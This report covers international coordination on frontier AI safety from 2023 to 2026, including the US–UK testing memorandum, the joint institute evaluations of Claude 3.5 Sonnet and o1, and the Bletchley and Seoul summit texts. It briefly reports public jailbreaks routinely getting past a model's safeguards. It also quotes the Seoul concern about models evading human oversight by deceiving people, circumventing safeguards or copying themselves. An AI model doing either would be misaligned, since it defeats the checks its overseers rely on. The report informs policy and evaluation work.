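# International coordination on frontier AI safety in 2024: two-country deals, summits and national rules

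## What governments were trying to coordinate in 2024

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. In 2024 governments tried to manage their risks in three ways. Some made bilateral agreements, which are between two parties (the EU counts as one), as the US and the UK did in April. Many met at summits and in international organisations to work on multilateral texts, which involve three or more parties. Several also made rules at home, and the EU went furthest with its AI Act.

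The British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, two months before it held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and also includes narrower systems with similarly dangerous capabilities. This definition changes with the technology, so a list of frontier models from 2023 is of little use in 2026.

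### A few builders, users everywhere

Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The twelve language systems it lists as examples come from developers in six countries, and eight of them are American or Chinese. Development was more concentrated in the United States in April 2024, when Science|Business (2024), a news service on research policy, reported that most of the leading AI technology had come out of US industry. Users are spread much more widely. By the time of the 2026 report, at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, though the share was probably below 10% of the population across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most governments therefore have citizens who use frontier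 models but no frontier developer that their own laws can reach.

The harms that governments feared can spread beyond the developer's country. At Bletchley they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control", meaning a system that does not do what its makers intend. Malicious code written with a model's help in one country can hit a hospital in another, and a pathogen can spread across borders. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then copy and run. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so a ban in one country does little about copies elsewhere.

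The evidence for these fears was thin in 2023 and still uneven two years later. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. On evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the systems they reviewed could not yet pose a risk of loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They say ministers therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. This helps explain why so much of the early cooperation was on shared tests and science, which commit a government to very little.

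The governments at Bletchley called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and concluded that cooperation was the best way to address them. But a risk can cross borders without every country needing the same rule. The declaration left room for each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and law, and its signatories did not promise to align their rules.

### From declaration to statute

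Governments can coordinate through several kinds of document. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the title of an international instrument normally has no overriding legal effect. Whether the instrument is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties.

A declaration usually has the least legal force. Negotiators often choose the word because they want to state aspirations without taking on obligations. Some declarations are binding, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the UK and China, which was a treaty. The Bletchley Declaration is the usual non-binding kind, so a government that signed it and then did nothing might face criticism from the others but no legal claim.

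A memorandum of understanding is more specific. It sets out what two or more governments intend to do, often down to meetings, staff exchanges and the handling of information, and it needs no ratification. It normally has no legal force, but practice differs between the UK and the US, which signed the best-known AI memorandum. The UK uses memoranda for non-binding arrangements. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, a set of slides by a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry, lists the drafting habits that mark one: the signatories are "participants", never "parties", and they "will" do things where a treaty would say "shall". The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* tells American negotiators to avoid "will" as well, because in US practice it can still indicate a binding commitment, and adds that the US has signed memoranda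 it considers binding. Careful drafters therefore state in the text that the document creates no legal obligations.

If one side fails to deliver on a non-binding memorandum, the other can ask for talks. Hill advises against arbitration clauses, and his sample texts let either side leave on six months' written notice. The penalty for failing to deliver is political, and the State Department's lawyers say such a document may carry significant moral or political weight. That may be enough to make two allies keep their commitments if they want each other's help again the next year.

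Memoranda can also be secret, at least in Britain. The Inner Temple Library, a law library in London, says the UK does not publish its memoranda or register them with the United Nations. Individual departments do choose to release some. When a member of Parliament asked for a list, the government replied that it keeps no central record and leaves the filing to each department (*Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament).

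A company that signs a voluntary code promises, for example, to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it and to explain what it will do with the results. The code itself carries no penalty for breaking the promise, though customers and journalists may notice, and a legislature may decide to make the promise a legal duty. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks of this sort in 2025. They also found that a small number of jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of the practice into law.

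A treaty in force is legally binding on the states that are party to it. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codified the rules, requires them to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Many treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, typically with its parliament's approval. After signing but before ratifying, a state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join.

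If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, Article 60 lets the other party terminate or suspend the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the remaining parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. These remedies release the injured party from its own obligations. They do not automatically let it take the offender to court or have it fined, though a treaty can provide for more. Because the parties are states and international organisations, a treaty about AI usually binds companies only after a government has written its terms into domestic law.

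A statute binds companies directly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes statutes and the regulations that executives adopt as "hard law", and standards, codes and principles as "soft law". One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law that bars employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. If an employer skips the audit, public authorities can act without asking another government for help. However, a statute applies only where the legislature has authority. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute because the next president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

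### Harmonisation, interoperability and mutual recognition

Suppose a company makes electric kettles in Korea and also sells them in Australia. Korea lets the handle reach 50 degrees and Australia only 45. (The figures are invented.)

If the two governments harmonise their rules, they adopt the same limit, and the company can design one kettle for both markets. It may still have to pay for two tests, because a shared limit does not oblige either government to trust the other's laboratory. Under interoperability, each country keeps its own limit, but both measure the handle in the same way and report the result in the same form, so either government can check one laboratory report against its own rule. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's test or approval in place of its own. In the weaker version, Australia accepts a Korean laboratory's finding that the handle stays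 below 45 degrees. In the stronger version, it accepts the Korean approval itself, so a kettle whose handle reaches 50 degrees can be sold in Australia.

Trade officials have worked with these distinctions for decades. *Technical barriers to trade*, an overview of the World Trade Organization's agreement on product rules, explains that the agreement encourages members to base their rules on international standards while leaving them free to protect health, safety and the environment. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, treats harmonisation and mutual recognition as separate topics in its course on the agreement. The ANSI (2022) handbook, from the American standards body, uses the term "conformity assessment" for the testing side, which includes sampling, inspection, certification and the accreditation of laboratories.

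Writers on AI use these terms less strictly. Faveri and colleagues treat harmonisation and interoperability as effectively the same idea, simplifying the rules, and define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between them. Keeping the terms separate is more useful here, because two governments that disagree about the law can still agree on how to measure a model. *Position* (2026), whose full title calls for protocols like those of the International Organization for Standardization, relies on that possibility. Because similar AI systems face binding controls in the EU and a largely voluntary regime in the US, it proposes a standard "nutrition label", recording a system's bias, energy use and the origin of its data, that would travel with the system across borders. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent of the kettle test is a model evaluation, a structured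 test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Two governments might run the same evaluation long before either would accept the other's result instead of running its own.

### Safety institutes and regulators

New government bodies called AI safety institutes were to do this testing and to study the risks of advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical, had a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. The UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. It had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could act autonomously, or had weaknesses in their safeguards. The US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The Japanese institute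 planned to use other institutes' research and do none itself. As of October 2024, only the UK institute had published much about evaluations it had carried out.

A regulator can demand documents, ban a product and punish a company that disobeys. An institute without these powers has to ask a developer for access to an unreleased model, and the developer can refuse. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government still helped institutes negotiate access, since a company that refused might face compulsory rules. They also see an advantage in having no power to punish, because it keeps an institute out of much of the politics and paperwork. But it is awkward for an institute to depend on the goodwill of the companies it inspects, and critics questioned whether the institutes' closeness to industry would affect their impartiality.

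The EU AI Office had a safety unit and represented the EU at meetings of the safety institutes, but it was also responsible for regulating the AI market across the Union. Its meetings with its American counterpart were therefore between an enforcement body and a testing laboratory. China had no clear equivalent of a safety institute at the time. Araujo and colleagues mention a Chinese AI Safety Network but found little government involvement in it.

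### November 2023 to February 2025

- 1 November 2023: 28 countries, among them the US and China, and the EU agree on the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) announces the same day.
- 2 November 2023: Countries at the summit agree to support a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the chair's statement from the UK government (2023).
- November 2023: The UK and the US announce their safety institutes.
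- February 2024: Japan establishes its institute.
- March 2024: The European Parliament passes the AI Act.
- March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI.
- 1 April 2024: The US and the UK sign a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced models.
- 4–5 April 2024: The EU–US Trade and Technology Council meets in Leuven, Belgium.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva.
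- May 2024: The second AI summit takes place in Seoul.
- May 2024: Bengio's group issues an interim edition of its report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.
- May 2024: The UK and Canada announce a partnership on the science of AI safety.
- July 2024: The US institute and the EU AI Office open a technical dialogue.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
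- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature.
- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- November 2024: Canada launches its safety institute.
- November 2024: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI.
- 29 January 2025: The UK government (2025) publishes the first full International AI Safety Report.
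- February 2025: The third summit takes place in Paris.
- February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.

### Four questions about a two-country deal

A deal between two countries may well carry out something that a summit promised. The governments at Bletchley resolved to support a scientific network that would include both bilateral and wider collaboration, so two institutes that test a model together can fairly claim to be doing the summit's work. The claim is stronger if they did something they would not have done without the summit.

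If a two-country deal serves as a model for a wider agreement, the later text should contain wording from the deal or test methods that the two countries had already tried with each other.

A two-country deal may be a substitute for a broader agreement that governments cannot reach. Two governments can sign a memorandum quickly, while a treaty has to wait for parliaments to ratify it or for a rival power to join the negotiations. Evidence of such a substitution would be a larger negotiation that stalled or that no government dared to start.

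A two-country deal can also leave other countries out. When the US and the UK signed theirs in April 2024, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who heads the software company Iris.ai, told Science|Business that failing to bring in a wider range of voices risked fragmented approaches across the major regions. A deal can have this effect even when it does what a summit asked for. For example, two institutes could test a model jointly, as their ministers promised, but not share the results with the other 26 countries that were at Bletchley.

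## The US–UK agreement of April 2024 and the joint model tests

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024, and it took effect immediately. Under it, the two countries' AI safety institutes, both about five months old, were to work together on testing advanced models. In a statement to members of Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), Donelan said the memorandum would let the institutes "follow through on commitments" made at the Bletchley summit.

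### What the two governments agreed

The public terms come from the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note that officials issued the day after the signing. They say it "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. Neither the note nor Donelan's statement directs readers to a full text, and the UK does not usually publish its memoranda. The signed document may therefore contain terms that the summary leaves out, such as a notice period for leaving the agreement.

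The institutes intended to build an "interoperable programme of work", and the note lists five activities under it. They planned to develop a shared approach to model evaluations, covering methods, infrastructure and processes. For this to be useful in practice, British and American testers would have to be able to give a model the same task, with the same tools and number of attempts, and score the answer in the same way. Otherwise, a difference between their results could come from the testing rather than the model. Donelan told Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches.

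They also intended to perform "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", though the summary sets no date for it. This is the only item that an outsider could confirm was completed. Choosing a publicly accessible model makes sense because anyone can query one, so the two governments could promise the exercise without first asking a developer's permission.

The remaining plans are looser. The institutes would collaborate on technical research, partly to advance scientific knowledge and partly for "sociotechnical policy alignment", a vague phrase that seems to mean bringing the two countries' policies closer together. They would "explore" exchanges of staff, which they could do without exchanging anyone. They would also share information with one another, subject to conditions that proved important.

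Both governments also said they remained committed to "developing similar collaborations with other countries", individually and jointly, and to working with other governments on international standards for safety testing. Donelan said they would pursue this "bilaterally and multilaterally", including at the Seoul summit the following month.

### Why the word "contracts" matters

The institutes were to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The word "contracts" matters because the institutes could get unreleased models only with the developers' consent. The UK institute gets the models under voluntary agreements and still relies on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

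If a developer let the UK institute test a model before release on condition that only the developer and British officials see the results, the institute could not pass them to its American partner, whatever the memorandum says about sharing across the breadth of their work. The company would therefore control how much the two governments could tell each other about its model. It might have good reasons for this restriction, since test results can reveal trade secrets or a working method of bypassing the model's safeguards. The two governments could have avoided this problem only by passing laws that required access, and in April 2024 neither had such a law.

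The institutes, then abbreviated as US AISI and UK AISI, acknowledged this dependence in their first joint technical report. They planned further tests after the model's release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies".

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes published two joint evaluations before the end of 2024, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and one of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They tested both models before deployment, which went further than the April promise and required the developers' cooperation. The promise was to test a publicly accessible model, which neither was at the time. However, the institutes compared each one with older models that were publicly accessible, which fulfils the promise on a generous reading.

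The Sonnet results appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) is the Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute. The tests covered biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported results for o1 in the same areas, except safeguards.

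The institutes had what they call "a limited period" of access to both models before release, and they don't give the number of days in describing their method. Staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a small set of tasks and checked the results for technical faults that might be lowering the model's performance. They fixed the faults they found, then ran the full set. This took longer with o1 because the early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers had to adjust their prompts and add ways for the model to recover from errors. After the first full run, they fixed more faults and ran everything again. The early version also lacked some of the safety measures OpenAI planned for the public release.

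In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with its next action, and the program carries it out on a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the output to the next message. This continues until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps.

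To test cyber skills, the US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from public hacking competitions. Each challenge requires breaking into something to recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. The o1 model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and the main score counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read the transcripts and assessed how realistic the challenges were. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 private ones of its own, and graded them by the skill a human would need. Private tasks are useful because a developer cannot have trained its model on them, even by accident.

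The table gives the main published numbers. The figure in brackets is the score of the best comparison model.

| Model and area | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, biology | Below human experts on most multiple-choice questions; above them on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools | Not published |
| Sonnet, cyber | 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | 36% of "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges (29%) |
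| Sonnet, software and AI development | 57% average improvement of other AI models, where 100% is the most that humans achieved (48%) | 66% of software tasks (64%); 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
| Sonnet, safeguards | Publicly known jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks worked routinely |
| o1, cyber | 45% of 40 public challenges (35%) | 79% of "technical non-expert" challenges (90%); 46% of "apprentice" challenges (46%) |

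A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. The safeguard result is the clearest in the table, and it agrees with earlier research on other models.

Several of the other differences are small enough to be noise. On Cybench, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The institutes express uncertainty as a standard error, which is roughly the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For Sonnet's score, that is about 7 percentage points. o1's ten-point lead on the same challenges is more substantial, but its score has a standard error of about 8 points, so the evidence for a real difference is not overwhelming.

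The institutes warned against reading the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured a narrow set of abilities at one moment, with methods that were still changing. They had also spent far less on running each model than a human doing the same work would have cost, so a determined user might get better results. They added that a version of o1 that was better at using tools might have scored higher. Most of these limits mean that the tests probably understate what the models could do. The institutes showed their initial findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but could not have delayed either model.

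### How joint the tests were

MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported on the Sonnet results the day they came out. Its article, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel, quoting the institutes' own phrase "separate but complementary tests". It also noted that only the American results had appeared for biology.

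The technical reports support that description. Each institute ran "independent tests" and wrote its own chapters on method and results. The biology parts of the o1 and Sonnet reports have only American chapters. The UK institute said it was not publishing its Sonnet biology findings "at this time" and did not say why. It may have shared them privately with its American partner, as the memorandum allows, but the published reports don't show whether it did.

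The institutes also worked together on improving methods and interpreting results. They agreed on the areas to test, drew their comparison models from the same short list, built their agents to a common design and reported uncertainty in the same form. The US institute rebuilt the Cybench challenges to run on Inspect, a testing framework that the UK institute had developed. This is a modest example of the shared infrastructure in the April memorandum.

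The institutes mostly did not repeat each other's measurements, and their cyber results differed. The US institute found the new Sonnet slightly behind the best comparison model, while the UK institute found it ahead. With o1, the US institute found the model ahead, while the UK institute found it behind on the easier challenges and equal on the harder ones. The differences may be due to the different tasks or to chance, and nobody can tell which unless both institutes run the same tasks. Using different tests taught the institutes more together than either would have learned alone, but it did not check the accuracy of either one's measurements.

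The safeguard tests on Sonnet came closest to a replication. Both institutes attacked the model with publicly known jailbreaks, and both got past its safeguards. But they warned that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and that developers' definitions of acceptable use differ between jurisdictions, "including between the United States and the United Kingdom". Such differences would make a test standard harder to set for many countries than for two close allies with similar institutes.

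The tests therefore fulfilled part of what the ministers had promised by giving the two governments a common format and some common tools. Neither government gained grounds for mutual recognition, though the April summary had not promised this.

### The objection from Europe

When the memorandum appeared, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard of Iris.ai warned of fragmentation in AI regulation, particularly in Europe. The European Commission did not publicly share her alarm. A spokesperson told Science|Business that the EU welcomed cooperation among democracies and would keep working with both countries, bilaterally and in the G7, the UN and the Council of Europe. The Commission said it was in close contact with the UK, and it was about to announce its own channel between the EU AI Office and the US institute at a meeting in Leuven later that week.

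The Commission was days from presenting a two-country deal of its own, so it would have been odd for it to object to this one. Still, later events give its relaxed view some support. The UK and Canada announced a partnership the following month, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since run joint tests among more countries, first met that November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. The UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, with plans for coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

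The UK, at least, largely kept the promise of similar deals with other countries. Abildgaard's worry about regulation is harder to dismiss, because an agreement between two laboratories does not affect whether the EU, the UK and the US write compatible laws. The memorandum did not cause those laws to diverge, but its published terms included nothing that would have prevented this.

### New names and the Technology Prosperity Deal

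The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but its work is recognisably the same as in 2024. Its website describes that work as understanding the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose systems the institute tests.

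The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and neither the US institute nor its UK counterpart had "safety" in its name.

The two governments wrote that change of emphasis into a new agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which they signed on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum computing. This time the full text is public, as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*. Under one clause, the institutes are to promote "secure AI innovation" by working towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging talent. The White House press release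 *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

Like the 2024 summary, the September 2025 clause includes shared methods and staff exchanges. Exchanges are still listed as an aim, which suggests the institutes had not held them regularly. The clause does not mention a joint test, information sharing between the institutes, or similar arrangements with other countries. The items around it cover exports of American and British chips, data centres and models, and "pro-innovation" policy. The institutes' cooperation, which had been the whole subject of the April 2024 agreement, was now the last item in a list about AI in a much larger commercial package.

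The deal is explicitly non-binding and commits neither side to spend money. It becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement the two countries reached in May 2025. If trade talks stalled, the whole technology deal could stall too, including the clause on the institutes. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum contains no such condition.

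Within three months, in mid-December 2025, the US suspended the deal. British officials said Washington had pushed for concessions in areas of trade outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote publicly that work would resume once the UK made "substantial progress" in the trade talks, TRT World reported. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, names three disputes, none of them about how to test frontier models: Britain's food safety standards, its Online Safety Act and its Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users.

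Work on the deal restarted cautiously in February 2026, beginning with nuclear power and a possible joint summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. РИА Новости's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state news agency's account of the same Financial Times article, adds that the parts on AI and quantum computing were not progressing. This account is second-hand, and the Russian government has an interest in Anglo-American quarrels, but it fits what came later. At the end of October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still called the revival "partial", reporting that talks on the digital tax and online safety had stalled and that the US was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Companies had also abandoned some of the £31 billion of investment they announced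 alongside the deal.

The suspension did not necessarily end the institutes' cooperation. By its own terms, the 2025 deal does not alter existing agreements between the two governments, so the 2024 memorandum should have stayed in effect through both the new deal and its suspension.

### Access to models in 2026

A more direct threat came in September 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until US authorities had reviewed them. The stated aim was to ensure that American models were secure before foreign partners received them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

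The UK institute had already said that Anthropic was giving no organisation outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Nobody has shown that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 back because of the government's request. But the episode showed that the British institute's access depended on the consent of companies that had to consider what their own government wanted. The word "contracts" had only hinted at this weakness in 2024. The memorandum, as published, gave the UK no right to a model.

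The White House soon withdrew the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same month Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government to assess them. He was cautious about how long this would last, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

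The American institute, meanwhile, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The administration had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the institute no longer released its findings on how safely AI systems performed.

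The US institute's budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the US institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money.

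It is unclear whether the two institutes still test models together. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute published on 12 October, names CAISSI as a partner in the UK institute's three years of testing and research. This and Narayan's remarks are good evidence that some cooperation continues, but neither identifies a joint test, a model that both institutes examined, or a result that they produced together. The US institute has stopped publishing, so the lack of a new joint report does not prove that joint testing has ended, and it could be going on in private.

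The UK institute still runs its own tests. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed its hardest cyberattack test, a simulation of a research company's computer network. The test had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Two years earlier, the best models in the joint reports had failed more than half of the apprentice-level challenges. The newspaper does not mention an American partner in the new test.

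## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and their successors

When the British and American institutes tested models together, they were partly keeping promises their governments had made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. By the end of 2026, three more summits had followed, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each of the four produced at least one non-binding text that governments endorsed.

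### How a summit produces a text

The series has no permanent organiser. An Indian official told the Hindustan Times (*Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday*, 2026) that the choice of host is informal, like reserving a bus seat with a handkerchief. The host drafts a closing text, other governments' officials ask for changes, and each government then decides whether to sign.

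Papers from the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments meet, show that most of this work ends before a summit opens. On 5 February 2025 the Council opened a written vote on endorsing the Paris summit statement, which it extended twice. *End of Written Procedure* (Council of the European Union, 2025) reports that by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit, every delegation had agreed that the European Commission could endorse the statement for the EU. The notice labels the text an "NBI", presumably a non-binding instrument. Italy voted in favour but put on record that it might not join an AI platform announced in the statement, because it had seen too few details.

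A year later, EU delegations received a revised draft of the New Delhi text nine days before leaders met. That draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version almost word for word. It has a blank for the number of countries and the placeholders "A", "B", "C" for the endorsers. The leaders had very little left to negotiate, and a government that disliked the result could decline to endorse it.

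A host can also publish its own summary, which commits nobody else. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several proposals that went well beyond the declaration. Some participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until someone had proven it safe, or test models early in their training.

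### What Bletchley agreed, and with whom

The Bletchley Declaration is short and general, but 28 countries and the EU agreed to it, including the US and China. They accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The other signatories included Japan, Germany, Kenya, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The declaration's agenda is for governments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each to develop its own policies to deal with them. It gives developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans. It does not require a government to test anything, pass a law or meet a deadline. Its most definite promise is to meet again in 2024.

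On the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The governments committed, "depending on their circumstances", to developing public testing of models, and the companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. China had helped to write the general principles, but it was not in this group and had no part in the plan to test unreleased models.

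### Three government texts from Seoul

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, they kept the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Governments issued three easily confused texts at the summit. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three.

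Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day. Its parties are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU, the same group that had discussed testing at Bletchley. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", endorsed interoperability between national approaches, and supported creating more safety institutes.

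The same eleven parties annexed a Statement of Intent on safety science. They planned to make their technical methods more compatible, which "may include" sharing information about models, creating evaluations together and monitoring incidents. They also declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network", which became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November.

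Much of the Seoul text resembles the US–UK memorandum signed seven weeks earlier. This is only weak evidence that the memorandum served as a model, because both governments helped write the Seoul text and participants at Bletchley had discussed interoperability before the memorandum existed.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, on the second day. Three Bletchley countries, Brazil, China and Ireland, did not join it, while Mexico and New Zealand were new additions. Ireland's absence matters least because the EU endorsed the statement.

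The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended the Seoul summit in person and that China "engaged in" the day's discussions on safety. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was not part of the agreements. Neither source explains why, so it is unclear whether Beijing objected to the wording or simply preferred not to sign. At least one Chinese company joined the separate voluntary commitments that 16 AI firms made at the summit.

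### The promise to set severe-risk thresholds

The ministers' statement contains the most specific safety promise in the series. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". A usable threshold requires a defined dangerous capability, a test that measures it, a score at which concern begins, and some agreement about what happens when a model reaches that score. The phrase about mitigations means that testers would judge what the model could do without its safeguards. A model above the threshold would not necessarily be banned, because its developer might be able to reduce the risk enough to release it.

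Ministers supplied the first of these elements by naming two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help people outside government develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Ministers left the tests, scores and consequences for later, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit nine months away.

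Governments did not adopt a shared threshold at the Paris or New Delhi summit, and the Paris statement included no proposal for one. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that the EU circulated three days before the Paris summit, commends Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there. It contains no threshold, no proposal for one and no new deadline. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention thresholds. Officials may have worked on proposals in private.

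At Seoul, Donelan had said that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would decide together where risks become severe. The companies produced safety frameworks, but governments had not agreed on a threshold, so each company could set its own.

### The International AI Safety Report

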